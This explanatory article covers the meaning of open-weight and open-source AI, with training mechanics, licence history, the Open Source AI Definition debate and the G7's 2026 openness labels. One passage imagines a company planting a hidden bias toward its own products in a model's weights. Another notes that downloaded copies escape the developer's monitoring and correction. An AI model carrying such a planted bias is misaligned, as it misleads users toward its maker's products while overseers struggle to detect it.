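# Open-weight and open-source AI: what the terms mean, who uses them, and why weights matter for safety

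## What a model release contains, and what "open source" meant for software

An AI model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen are well-known examples. Developers, officials and newspapers often call such models "open source", a term that programmers coined in 1998 for software whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) considers "open-weight" more accurate for most publicly released models, because their developers publish neither the training data nor the training code. Many developers also attach licences that forbid uses an open source licence would have to allow. The wording matters for policy because governments are considering whether open models should face lighter or stricter rules, and any such rule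 has to specify which models it covers.

### How data becomes weights, and weights become answers

These models are neural networks, which are made of layers of small calculating units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes a result to the next layer. A weight is the strength of one connection. Together the weights hold everything the model can do, though any single one means almost nothing by itself. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters (the usual synonym for weights), of which 42 billion are active at any one time. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that a smaller Meta model, Muse Glimmer, has 30 billion, few enough for a home computer with one consumer graphics card.

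Developers set a model's weights through training rather than by hand. They first gather training data, which for a language model is text from across the internet and elsewhere. Staff and software clean and filter this text and remove duplicates. Training code then feeds the data through a network whose weights begin as random values. Most commonly, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. The code compares the prediction with the real continuation and scores the error. It then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η·∂E/∂w, where E is the error, ∂E/∂w is the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and η is a small step size that the developer picks.

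The code repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. For a leading model, this stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing such a system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Further training turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests.

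"Training code" includes the loop that adjusts the weights. The digital ministers of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, also include the programs that process and filter the data, the settings of the training run, the code for testing, and the specification of the network's architecture, which is the arrangement of layers and connections that the weights fit into.

When training ends, the weights are stored in a set of files. Answering a question then requires deployment code, also called inference code. This code loads the weights into the architecture, splits the user's text into fragments, converts the fragments into numbers and runs them through the layers. The result is a probability for every fragment that could come next. The code picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This process uses neither the training data nor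 the training code.

The OECD's *AI Openness* (2025), a primer for policymakers, explains that the architecture, the weights and some deployment code are enough to use a model. Outsiders can write the deployment code themselves or have a chatbot write it, but they can't replace the weights as easily. Some developers have published their training and deployment code but kept the weights. To get a working model, others must then repeat the training, and few people have the data or the computing power to do that for an advanced model.

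Changing a model costs far less than making one. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, using the same error-correcting procedure but starting from the existing weights and using a small set of new examples, such as radiology images, legal drafts or text in a language that was scarce in the original data. The weights usually change only slightly, and the model keeps most of what it had learned. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, which they generated with stronger models. People who can't afford to build a model can therefore still alter one if they have access to its weights.

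### Downloading a model and using a service

When someone asks ChatGPT a question, their text goes to computers that OpenAI controls, which send text back. The weights stay with the company. A model is closed if outsiders can use it only through a service run by its developer or a partner, or cannot use it at all. Bengio and colleagues distinguish several levels of access to closed models. Developers keep some models entirely private. The image generator Midjourney v7 is available through its maker's own application. Other companies' software can also send requests to Anthropic's Claude 4 through an application programming interface (API). OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune GPT-5 through its API. Customers supply the examples, while OpenAI runs the training and keeps the altered weights.

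Downloading a model gives the user control over that copy. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that the files of Muse Spark Open are available on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Meta advertises that the model can run on a high-end Apple desktop. A user who runs it there can fine-tune it without asking Meta and sends Meta no text, which is an advantage for a hospital or a law firm. Meta cannot watch what that user does, recall the copy or force a correction onto it. By contrast, the provider of a closed model can refuse a customer, record requests and replace the model overnight.

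### What "open source" has meant since 1998

Most commercial software exists in two forms. Programmers write source code, text in a language such as C that other programmers can read. A compiler translates it into instructions that a machine can run but people can hardly read. A company that ships only the machine's version keeps control of the program, because customers can run it but cannot easily see how it works or change it. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) recounts that in the 1950s users normally had the source code too. Proprietary programs later spread, and the free software movement arose in the 1980s in reaction to them.

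The Free Software Foundation's *What is Free Software?* lists the four freedoms the movement demands: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions. "Free" refers to permission, so a free program may still cost money. Studying or changing a program is hard without its source code, so the Foundation treats access to the code as a precondition.

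The term "open source" came later, from people who wanted to appeal to businesses. According to the Open Source Initiative (2006), participants in a strategy session in Palo Alto on 3 February 1998 chose the phrase, which Christine Peterson had suggested. Netscape had just announced that it would release the source code of its web browser, and they wanted a label without the political connotations of "free software". Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens founded the Initiative later that month. To write its Open Source Definition, the Initiative took the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, and removed the references to Debian. The definition has barely changed since, apart from one clause that the Initiative added in 2004. Governments and standards bodies rely on the Initiative's list of licences that satisfy the definition.

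The definition sets ten conditions that amount to almost the same thing as the four freedoms. The Free Software Foundation dislikes the newer term "open source", but accepts that nearly all open source programs are free in its own sense. The conditions that matter most for AI concern source code and discrimination. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) requires a program to come with source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". Deliberately scrambled code and the intermediate output of a translation tool do not count.

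Under the definition, an open source licence may not exclude any person, group or field of activity; the Initiative's examples of fields are business and genetic research. There is no exception for harmful purposes, so a licence that let everyone use a program for everything except building weapons would not qualify as open source. A licence may remind users of export controls, which bind them by law anyway, but may not include those controls in its terms.

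Some companies publish their source code but withhold some of these permissions. Programmers call this source-available software. HashiCorp, which makes tools for managing cloud computing, moved its products to such a licence in 2023, complaining that other vendors profited from open source work without contributing to it. HashiCorp's *Business Source License* (2023) lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code, but not use it in a paid product that competes with HashiCorp's own. Each version switches to an open source licence after four years.

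### Which components, and on what terms

Model releases differ in which components the developer publishes (the weights, deployment code, training code and training data) and in what the licence permits people to do with them. The G7 ministers list those four components and "use restrictions" as the elements that decide how open an AI is, and they have built a set of labels from the combinations.

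The answers vary independently. Mistral, a French company, released the weights of its Mixtral models under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence that asks for little beyond attribution. Anyone may run Mixtral for any purpose, sell products built on it and publish altered versions. Mistral did not release the training data or the training code, and a founder of the company has described its data, and its ways of filtering and generating data, as its competitive advantage. On permissions Mixtral passes the software test comfortably. It fails on components alone. (Apache 2.0 is also the licence that Meta chose for the weights of Muse Glimmer, according to Davison.)

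Meta releases its Llama models with deployment code but no training code, and under a restrictive licence. Bengio and colleagues give these as the reasons Llama does not usually count as open source. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama 3, which excludes certain users and uses and so violates both bans on discrimination in the 1998 definition.

BigScience, an international research collaboration, published the weights, data and code of its language model BLOOM with a licence that forbids some uses. Such restrictions can have motives other than commercial self-interest. Paris and colleagues describe a family of "responsible AI" licences whose drafters wanted to prevent misuse while keeping most of the benefits of openness. Calling both BLOOM and Mixtral "open source" obscures a difference that matters to users, because a researcher who wants to know how a model was made will learn much more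 from BLOOM, while a business that wants to avoid restrictions on use will prefer Mixtral.

### Why the software term fits models badly

Programmers write the code that trains a model, and a computer then calculates the model's weights from data. The OECD calls it misleading to describe weights as open source, because weights are the result of a training process, whereas source code consists of instructions that programmers write. The phrase "source code" is also ambiguous for a model, since it could refer to the training code, the deployment code or both, and a developer can publish either without the other. Licences written for source code do not apply directly to weights.

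A defender of the term "open source" might reply that a compiled program, like a model's weights, is the product of a calculation. A machine can run either one, but a person cannot read it. On this analogy, the data and the training code are the source code, so releasing only the weights is like shipping a program without its source code.

The analogy fails on cost, though. An ordinary computer can rebuild a web browser from its source code in hours, whereas rebuilding a leading model from its data and code takes a computing budget that few organisations have. Paris and colleagues conclude that publishing the code and the know-how does not spread AI capabilities the way it spreads software. The analogy also fails on modification, because people who receive only a model's weights can fine-tune them cheaply and often to great effect, while those who receive only a compiled program can change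 little in it.

That leaves the "preferred form" test without a clear answer. The Free Software Foundation explains source code as whatever form a developer changes in order to develop the program. A developer can change the weights to give a model a new tone or have it draft contracts, but has to go back to the data and train again to get a version that never saw certain documents. Both are ordinary ways of modifying a model. The drafters of the 1998 definition had in mind programs with one source, and their definition gives no way to choose between the weights and the data. In 2022 the Open Source Initiative began work on a separate definition for AI, which it published in October 2024.

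## Can a model be open source without its training data?

The Open Source Initiative decided that it can, provided the developer describes the data closely enough. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, which it released on 28 October 2024, keeps the four freedoms and the "preferred form" condition. For a machine-learning system, according to the Open Source Initiative, that form consists of:

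- the weights and any other parameters, on terms that the Initiative has approved;
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the programs that filtered the data, the settings of the training run and the architecture, under licences that the Initiative has approved;
- "data information", an account of the training data from which a skilled person could build "a substantially equivalent system".

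The data information has to describe where all the data the developer used came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. It also has to list all the data that is available publicly or from third parties, sometimes for a fee, and explain where to get it.

The Open Source Initiative applies the same requirements to anyone who calls only a model, or only its weights, open source. A company that publishes a weights file under Apache 2.0 must also publish the training code and information about the training data before the Initiative will accept the term "open source".

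### What the developer may keep back

The developer may withhold some of the data itself. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes by legal status. The developer must share open data, which anyone may copy and pass on. The developer only has to give full details of where to find public data, which others can inspect for as long as it stays online, and obtainable data, which they can get from someone else, perhaps by paying. The fourth class is data that the developer cannot share, such as medical records. The developer must describe such records well enough for a hospital to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

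The Definition itself is looser than the Initiative's explanations of it. It requires descriptions and lists, which a developer could provide without releasing any of the training data. The duty to share open data appears only in the Initiative's answers. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) goes further and summarises the requirement as the complete training data, or detailed information where the data can't be distributed. None of these texts contains a firm test of when data counts as unshareable. The answers mention only "explainable reasons", so the developer makes the first judgement.

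Developers can sometimes lawfully train on data that they can't lawfully share. Exceptions in EU copyright law let them train on copyrighted works but don't let them redistribute those works. Patients may agree to let a developer train on their records and still object to publication. Copyright also differs between countries (the Initiative's example is Italy's state copyright on the statue of David), so a developer who can lawfully use some data at home can't promise that a user abroad can too. The Initiative argues that if the Definition required developers to share all their training data, open source AI would shrink to a tiny niche of models that developers can train on open data alone.

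Volunteers tested existing models against the Definition before its release. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably pass under different licences. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible terms, or both. The Initiative doesn't regard these results as certifications, and it reviews only legal documents, not individual AI systems.

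### Is the training data the source code?

Many critics want the data itself. Their argument starts from the Initiative's own condition:

1. A work is open source only if people receive it in the form that a developer would prefer to modify.
2. For a model, that form is the training data together with the training code.
3. A weights-only release contains neither.

A weights-only release is therefore not open source, however permissive its licence. The Open Source Initiative does accept a model released with its weights, its code and a full description of private training data, but Premise 2 would disqualify that model too.

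Only premise 2 is open to dispute. Premise 3 follows from the meaning of "weights-only". Both sides accept premise 1, which appears in the 1998 definition and, as the website All Things Open notes in defending the data rule, in the GNU General Public License, a widely used free software licence.

The best-known argument for requiring training data is a thought experiment from the Open Source Initiative's discussion forum. In *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition*, a participant imagines that every compiled copy of PostgreSQL, an open source database program, disappears. Anyone with the source code could compile it again. If every copy of Llama's weights disappeared, nobody could rebuild them without the training data and training code, which Meta has not published. The participant concludes that weights correspond to a compiled program, and that the training data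 and code together correspond to its source code.

The experiment shows that people who rely on Llama, unlike those who rely on PostgreSQL, depend on copies of a file they can't regenerate. But premise 2 is about modification, not replacing a lost copy, and people can sometimes do one without being able to do the other. If Meta's training data vanished and the weights remained, thousands of people would go on fine-tuning Llama exactly as they do now, whereas work on PostgreSQL would all but stop if its source code vanished and only compiled copies remained.

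Even the original test is less clear-cut than it looks. Someone with Llama's data and code would still need to pay for the training, and they might not get quite the same model. The Initiative points out that even the creators of such systems find training hard to replicate reliably. The Definition sets a milder version of the same test by asking for information that would let others build a "substantially equivalent" system. It is unclear whether a description can ever be enough to pass it. The forum participant had yet to see any data scientist explain how to recreate a model without access to the data.

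Opponents of premise 2 reply that people modify models by changing the weights. A contributor to another thread, *Training data access*, argues that the original data can be useful for this but isn't necessary, and can't be edited directly the way source code can. A programmer can usually predict what changing a line of source code will do, but someone who deletes a document from a training set of trillions of words can't predict how the model will change. The same contributor adds that a finished model's decisions stay mostly obscure even to people who have all of its training data.

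Rebuilding a model is also expensive. Thierry Carrez, vice chair of the Initiative's board, argued at a conference in Raleigh the day after the release that if only a handful of companies and governments have the resources to rebuild models, rebuilding is not a practical goal for open source AI (Brockmeier, 2024, *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*). Meanwhile, cheaper ways of fine-tuning and patching models keep improving.

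Readers of Brockmeier's article objected in the comments. One pointed out that people can rebuild small models on ordinary hardware, and that these are the models outsiders can use to learn how the process works. Another recalled that computers and compilers were scarce in the early days of open source too, and that nobody lowered the standard for that reason. The first objection seems right, but it doesn't help with a model that has hundreds of billions of parameters. The second assumes that costs will fall. Carrez's argument also has a more basic problem. Few people can afford to retrain a model, but that doesn't show what those few would prefer to work from. A university consortium with the money would want the data, and could publish the result for everyone else.

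Some changes to a model also require its training data, whatever the budget. Russ Allbery, a Debian contributor, argues this in a post to the project's mailing list, *Re: Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025), though Allbery accepts that weights are enough for some modifications. If a company has planted a bias towards its own products in its model, people with the data have at least a chance of finding the responsible examples and, for a smaller model, of training a clean version. Reverse engineering the bias from the weights alone is much harder. Allbery also expects source code to show how its author built the program, and weights don't show the equivalent choices for a model, such as how to label the examples.

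Premise 2 is false as stated, because developers prefer the weights for some changes and the data for others. A weaker premise still holds, namely that the preferred form for some important changes includes the data and the training code.

Whether the weaker premise is enough depends on how much premise 1 demands. The Initiative says the "preferred form" rule is meant to guarantee everyone the same ability as the original developers to "fork" a work, or start an independent version of it. By that standard, a weights-only release fails because its developer can retrain the model without certain documents and outsiders cannot. But a model with private training data seems to fail too, however well the data is described, because its developer has records that nobody else has. The Initiative answers that others can drop the private data and retrain on the rest, or substitute private data of their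 own. That gives them a better starting point than weights alone, but not one equal to the developer's.

Allbery rejects equal access as the test of whether a model is free software. If a developer has deleted the training data, everyone has the same access to it, so the model passes that test. Allbery would still refuse to call the model free software, because nobody can inspect how the developer made it.

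### Critics and defenders

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, holds premise 2 in full. *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (Schneier, 2024) argues that training data is a neural network's source code because it is how the model gets programmed, and calls the Definition "terrible" for allowing secret data and secret mechanisms. He is mistaken about the mechanisms, since the Definition requires the complete training code, but partly right about the data, since a developer can withhold some of it but must describe what is withheld. Schneier also suspects that companies have co-opted the Initiative. Its executive director, Stefano Maffulli, replied under the post that corporations like Meta vehemently oppose the Definition because it would take away their freedom to decide what "open source AI" means.

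The Initiative denies that data programs a model in any ordinary sense. People wrote the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and anyone can read it and reliably rebuild it. A language model, by contrast, acquires its abilities during training, often in ways its developers can neither predict nor explain. This is a fair objection to the word "programmed", but it doesn't support choosing the weights instead, because nobody wrote the weights either, and they are far harder to read than the data.

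The Free Software Foundation reaches the strict conclusion with a different argument. Its newsletter, *Free Software Supporter* (2024), reports a preliminary statement that a machine-learning application is free only if both its software and its training data carry the four freedoms. But the Foundation does not consider the data to be source code. In slides for FOSDEM, a conference for free software developers, it states that the non-software parts of a model have no equivalent of source code. It wants the data to be free because it believes users should control their own computing, which requires being able to retrain a model from scratch as well as fine-tune it. Someone unconvinced by premise 2 could still accept this argument.

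The Foundation and the Initiative both expect personal medical data to stay private, but they classify applications trained on it differently. A forum thread, *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, quotes the Foundation as accepting that developers may have valid moral reasons to withhold such data. The Foundation would call the resulting application nonfree, but thinks using it could be ethically excusable. The Initiative would call it open source if the developer supplied everything else.

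Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, wanted a rule requiring that others be able to reproduce the model. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, Kühn (2024) described the release as the moment software freedom advocates had feared for decades. According to the Foundation's summary, he objected in particular to the Initiative's reasoning that a definition no existing system could meet would be pointless.

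That reasoning has become less convincing. In its 2025 report, the Initiative itself praised the OLMo project for developing models entirely from open datasets. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) mentions Boltz-1, which researchers at an MIT clinic for machine learning in health released with its training data, and which matched the best performance in its field. The paper adds that such projects usually attract less attention and use than large companies' models. A definition that required open training data would therefore have included some models, though not the best-known ones, and would still have excluded any that depend on patients' records.

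Debian has not settled the matter, although the 1998 definition descends from its guidelines. In April 2025 Mo Zhou proposed that models without their original training data or training program do not comply with those guidelines, and so cannot go into the main section of Debian's archive. Eight other developers seconded the proposal, but Zhou later withdrew it, according to Debian's *General Resolution* (2025). Other members had drafted alternatives, including one by Aigars Mahinovs based on the Initiative's idea of data information. *Re: Draft: Proposal Alternative* (2025), by the person who wrote a rival draft, says Mahinovs dealt better with data that nobody may distribute, such as the private emails used to train a spam filter. The rival draft's test was whether people could modify the model in practice.

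The Initiative's board defended the Definition in Raleigh as a compromise that it expects to revise. Carrez was "very sympathetic" to the dissenters but thought that translating the old definition clause by clause would not repeat the success of open source software in AI, which he saw as the aim. Sayeed Choudhury said that pending regulation had spurred the Initiative on, because lawmakers were using "open-source AI" without defining it, and called the result stable but not permanent. (The G7 ministers have since adopted a stricter rule on data for their own open source label.) Tracy Hinds offered "Can I fork it?" as an everyday test. By that test the Initiative's position is weaker than the board seemed to think, since people routinely fork weights-only models by fine-tuning them and publishing the results.

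Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes about software licences, doubts that the Initiative is entitled to settle the question. Mitchell's *Open Source When We Say So* focuses on the phrase "OSI-approved", which the Definition applies to the terms for all three components. The 1998 definition never mentions the Initiative. In the past, the Initiative refused to approve some licences that met its definition but duplicated more popular ones, and programs under those licences were still open source. Under the new text, if a developer published the data, code and weights under a new licence that allows everything, the package would not be open source AI until the Initiative approved the licence. Mitchell suspects this was a drafting mistake, though a revealing one, and a small amendment would fix it. More broadly, Mitchell doubts that anyone needs an authority to rule on what is mostly a marketing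 term, given that companies such as Meta kept using "open" as they pleased while the Initiative drafted its text.

The drafting process did not strengthen the Initiative's claim. A forum member who signs as Sam transcribed all 18 public meetings on the Definition. In *The Missing Third Leg*, Sam alleges that the volunteers' votes favoured requiring training data and that the organisers then disowned the count, saying it was never meant to be scientific, representative or democratic. The Initiative says the volunteers rated the code for training and data processing as more important for modifying a system than access to the data. Sam openly opposes the outcome, but if Sam quotes the organisers correctly, their remark makes it hard to cite the votes as support for either rule. Cassel (2024), in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition*, counted at least 20 organisations that endorsed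 the Definition within weeks, including Mozilla and the Eclipse Foundation.

### What people who run the models want

Most people in this debate are licensing specialists, officers of software foundations or longtime free software developers. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, instead studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run and adapt open-weight models on their own machines. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025 and used software to group the posts into 56 topics. From the 23 topics relevant to their questions, they took the posts with the most comments and discarded threads that dealt only with closed models, operating-system trouble or particular hardware. One researcher then read the discussions, coded them for recurring themes and discussed the interpretations with the rest of the team.

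The paper gives two sizes for its final sample, 134 posts with 2,270 comments and 124 posts with 14,813 comments. Of the 134 posts, 55 were about what openness means and why people adopt open models.

Lee and colleagues found that members knew what was missing from most releases and argued about it at length. But members also assumed they could not retrain a large model, so access to the full training pipeline had little practical value for most of them. One called the source of a language model "economically useless" compared with the weights. Another, who lacked the computing power to retrain anything, credited Meta with upholding the "spirit" of open source. Restrictive licences didn't bother these members much either, because the commercial limits were far above anything an individual or ordinary business was likely to reach.

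The forum members' behaviour fits what they said. When one member published a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM but could not afford to make larger ones, others donated computing power and trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. They shared these with the forum in compressed formats that run on home computers.

This is good evidence that hobbyists modify models by fine-tuning them, but weaker evidence about opinion in general. The researchers identified themes without counting how many people held each view, and the forum attracts people whose main interest is running models at home. Usefulness also doesn't settle what a word means. Most users of a program never look at its source code, as the PostgreSQL thought experiment's author remarked, and no one takes this to mean that a program without source code is open source.

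Some forum members also wanted to apply the term strictly, but they disagreed on how. One group wanted the data, code and weights to be open, so that others could rebuild the model. The other reasoned from software licences, which have never required a program's icons and other fixed assets to be open, only that users be allowed to replace them. This group put weights in the same category as icons, so they considered a system open source if its deployment code was.

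### Where that leaves a weights-only release

A release of weights alone isn't open source on any of these views if its licence restricts use. Pamela Chestek, another member of the Initiative's board, pointed out in Raleigh that a commercial limitation disqualifies a system regardless of its training data. Llama's licence has such a limitation, so Llama isn't open source. A model like Mixtral is harder to classify, because its weights are under Apache 2.0 but its training data and training code aren't released.

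None of the Initiative, Schneier, the Free Software Foundation, Kühn or the supporters of Zhou's proposal would call Mixtral open source, though they disagree about nearly everything else in the Definition. The Initiative would object that Mixtral lacks the code and the data information. The others would also object that it lacks the data itself.

Two arguments support calling a model open source without its training data. The first compares weights to a program's icons. This is weak because a program still runs without its icons, while deployment code without weights produces nothing useful, and hardly anyone can supply their own weights. The second argument is that weights are the preferred form for modification because people modify models by fine-tuning them. A rule based only on practical modification, like the rival Debian draft, could lead to the same result. This argument is stronger,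 and it fits someone who fine-tunes another company's model without ever having had the original data, but it doesn't fit Mistral, which can go back to its data and retrain.

Several of the strictest critics approved of publishing weights and only wanted a different term for it. The critic who posed the thought experiment called the practice "really great" and suggested "open weights", "free weights" or "open model". Schneier, who conceded that the Initiative had a point about medical records, also proposed "open weights".

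## What "open-weight", "weights-available" and "source-available" mean

Schneier and others proposed the name "open weights" for releases like Mixtral. The name has caught on, but people use it in two senses. Researchers who study AI risk usually call a model open-weight if the public can download its weights, whatever the licence. Software licensing specialists also require an open source licence, as have the G7's digital ministers since May 2026. The two groups disagree about whether Llama 4 is open-weight, for example, because the public can download it but Meta's licence restricts its use.

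### The proposals of 2023

Developers published model weights long before they agreed on a name for the practice. OpenAI released GPT-2's weights in 2019. The need for a name became more pressing in February 2023, when Meta announced the first Llama and offered its weights to approved researchers under a licence that prohibited commercial use. Somebody leaked the weights about a week later.

On 8 June 2023, in *Toward an Open Weights Definition*, the technology licensing lawyer Heather Meeker (2023) called for a standard and announced that OSS Capital, an investment firm, had put a draft online for comment. She wanted licences for weights to follow the four freedoms of free software, above all the freedom to use a work for any purpose, and to keep the open source ban on discrimination. The draft left out privacy, human rights and whether a developer had cleared the rights in its training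 data. Meeker considered these subjects important but slow to settle, and thought developers and users needed a definition soon. She thought the hardest part was deciding what a developer must disclose for the licensed material to count as open.

The project's own licence does not address that question. The *Open Weights Permissive License Version 1.0.0*, as listed in ScanCode LicenseDB, lets recipients do anything the licensor could otherwise forbid under copyright, patent or trade secret law. Anyone who passes the material on must mention the licence. It does not require publishing training data or code, so a developer could apply it to a file of weights alone.

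Meeker didn't claim to have invented the phrase. Her partner at OSS Capital, Joseph Jacks, had already posted about the issue, and the Open Source Initiative credits her with formalising discussions that were under way. Sid Sijbrandij's *AI weights are not open "source"* (27 June 2023) described "Open Weights" as "already gaining traction". It is unclear who used the phrase first.

Sijbrandij, an investor who co-founded the software company GitLab, objected to "open source" for the same reason as the OECD, that weights are not source code. With Meeker's advice, Sijbrandij sorted licences into five categories and proposed applying them to each component of a model separately:

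- **Proprietary:** nobody may use the component without the owner's explicit permission.
- **Collaborator:** approved recipients may use it non-commercially under a confidentiality agreement. Sijbrandij put the first Llama's weights here.
- **Available:** anyone may download and use it, but not commercially.
- **Ethical:** commercial use is allowed, but the licence forbids certain fields or kinds of behaviour. The "responsible AI" licences belong here.
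- **Open:** the licence meets all ten conditions of the 1998 Open Source Definition.

At least among people who tried to define it, "open weights" originally described what others were permitted to do with a model's weights. They called weights that anyone could download but not sell "available weights", and BLOOM's would have been "ethical weights".

Llama 2, which Meta released three weeks later, doesn't fit the scheme neatly. Its licence allows most companies to use the model commercially and forbids some uses, which suggests the "ethical" category. But its best-known condition, that companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for a separate licence, has little to do with ethics, and neither does its ban on using the model's outputs to train other large language models. Licences that combine commercial and ethical restrictions are hard to sort by motive.

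### Writers who kept "open source", and one outlet that didn't

Researchers writing about public weights in 2023 had to choose their own term. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked whether developers should release models that might help people build weapons or attack infrastructure. They used "open-source" for any model whose architecture and trained weights were public and free of charge, while acknowledging that Llama 2 was not open source in the strict sense.

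They had two reasons for setting licences aside. Once a model is public, developers can hardly trace breaches of its licence or enforce the terms. A licence also won't deter someone who intends serious harm. These are good reasons for leaving licences out of an analysis of misuse, but not for using the word "open-source", which the authors defended mainly as increasingly common usage. They needed a word for public weights. Elizabeth Seger and Ben Bucknall, two of the authors, later contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which calls almost the same set of models "open-weight".

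Others made different compromises. *PRISM* (2024), a framework for making public models safer, used "open foundation model" for any foundation model with downloadable weights, and acknowledged that some people define openness differently. A foundation model is one trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. The AI newsletter Interconnects, in *If it's not fully closed ML, it's open*, proposed keeping "open-source" for weights that are fully available and usable without restriction. That would exclude Llama 2 because of its licence, but include models with secret training data. It is essentially what licensing specialists call "open weights". A blog post also about the Llama 2 release, *LLaMA2 isn't "Open Source"*, found that most AI engineers already used "open source" to mean only "downloadable weights".

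An updated headline from July 2023 on the technology news site Ars Technica used a term from software, calling Llama 2 "a source-available AI model" (quoted in Open Source Initiative, 2023). The term fits as far as the licence goes. Like HashiCorp's customers, Llama's users get the product and most, but not all, of the permissions that an open source licence would give them.

The word "source" makes "source-available" a poor description of Llama. In software, the term means that people can read the code. Nobody can read weights in that way, and Meta withheld the training data and training code, which are the closest equivalent to source code. Meta did publish some source code with the first Llama, but PBS's *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI?* identifies it as the inference code. Meta released that code under the GNU General Public License, a free software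 licence, but restricted the weights, which were the part people wanted.

The Open Source Initiative had a similar doubt about the term "open source". In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it objected to the licence and also questioned whether the term could apply at all to a model made up of several kinds of resource.

Ars Technica changed its vocabulary within a year. Pixel Envy's *Meta's A.I. Models and 'Open Source'* quotes Benj Edwards, who wrote in July 2024 that the site had been calling such releases "open weights". He applied the term both to models with restrictive licences, such as Llama 3.1, and to models released without training data. Meeker and Sijbrandij would not have called Llama 3.1 "open weights". "Weights-available" would have suited it better, because it refers to weights rather than source code and, like "source-available", indicates that the licence withholds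 some rights.

### The Open Source Alliance's draft

Licensing specialists returned to the narrower meaning in 2025. *Open Weight Definition Adds Balance To Open Source AI Integrity* (Bridgwater, 2025) reported in January that the Open Source Alliance had opened a draft definition for public comment. The Alliance presented it on 11 February at the AI Action Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in Paris. The Alliance's *Open Weight Definition Aims to Prevent Open Source AI "Open Washing"* (2025) says the definition is meant to give developers who do not publish their training data an honest label. "Open washing" means advertising a product as more open than it is.

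The Alliance holds that training data is a model's source code. On that view, a developer who withholds the data can never call the model open source, whatever the reason. OpenWeight's draft *Open Weight Definition (OWD)* therefore tells developers to say "open weight" whenever the source data is unavailable or lacks a suitable licence. This applies even if the developer withholds only patients' records, although the Open Source Initiative would accept such a model as open source AI.

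The drafters changed the 1998 definition as little as they could. They kept ten criteria, which Belshaw reproduces in *What do we mean when we talk about 'openness' in (generative) AI?*. A licence may not discriminate against people or fields of activity, so Llama's does not qualify. It also may not require a royalty or depend on a particular product. The most revealing change is to the second criterion, which in the 1998 definition requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. The Alliance instead requires weights in the form a practitioner would *use*, which avoids the dispute over whether weights or data are the preferred form for modification.

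The same criterion rules out deliberately scrambled weights and training checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that a developer saves partway through training. Compressed versions are acceptable only if the developer clearly distinguishes them from the original. Without such a rule, a company could publish a half-trained or degraded model and claim the label.

According to Bridgwater, the draft definition protects the freedoms to use and share a model but not necessarily those to study and modify it. Its criteria do require a licence to allow modified versions, so people may modify the weights, but it does not give them the training data that some modifications require.

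Amanda Brock, chief executive of the open-technology campaign group OpenUK, welcomed the draft because she prefers to define openness component by component. She thought it was a mistake to try to define "open source AI" as a whole. The Alliance's text is still marked "Draft v0.1", but the ministers who took up the subject the following year also started from the components.

### The four labels of the G7

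On 29 May 2026, in Paris, the digital and technology ministers of the G7 approved a shared vocabulary for AI openness. They start from the position that openness is a spectrum, and they ask people not to use "open" without further explanation. At a minimum, anyone who describes an AI as open should state which components are available and whether restrictions apply. The ministers then define four labels, all of them for AI released free of charge:

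| Label | Weights and deployment code | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Required | Required | All of it | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Required | Required | All of it, or information about any data that the developer cannot share | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Required | Not required | Not required | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Required | Not required | Not required | Restricts use |

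Commercial, geographical and use-based restrictions all put a model in the bottom row. Examples are a cap on the size of a customer's business, an exclusion of European users and a ban on military applications. Sijbrandij had separated non-commercial licences from ethical ones, but the ministers merge them under his word "available". The merged label doesn't show why a developer restricts a model, but users can apply it without judging the developer's motives.

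The G7 ministers call their vocabulary a "non-binding reference", and it does not change national or international rules. They encourage member states to use the labels as a technical reference, but a company that advertises a Weights Available model as open source does not break any G7 rule.

According to the Open Source Initiative (2026), its staff worked with the G7 for three months, helped draft the text and joined the negotiations online and in Paris. Its executive director, Duane O'Brien, presented a summary to the ministers. In a separate declaration, the ministers thanked the Initiative for its contribution.

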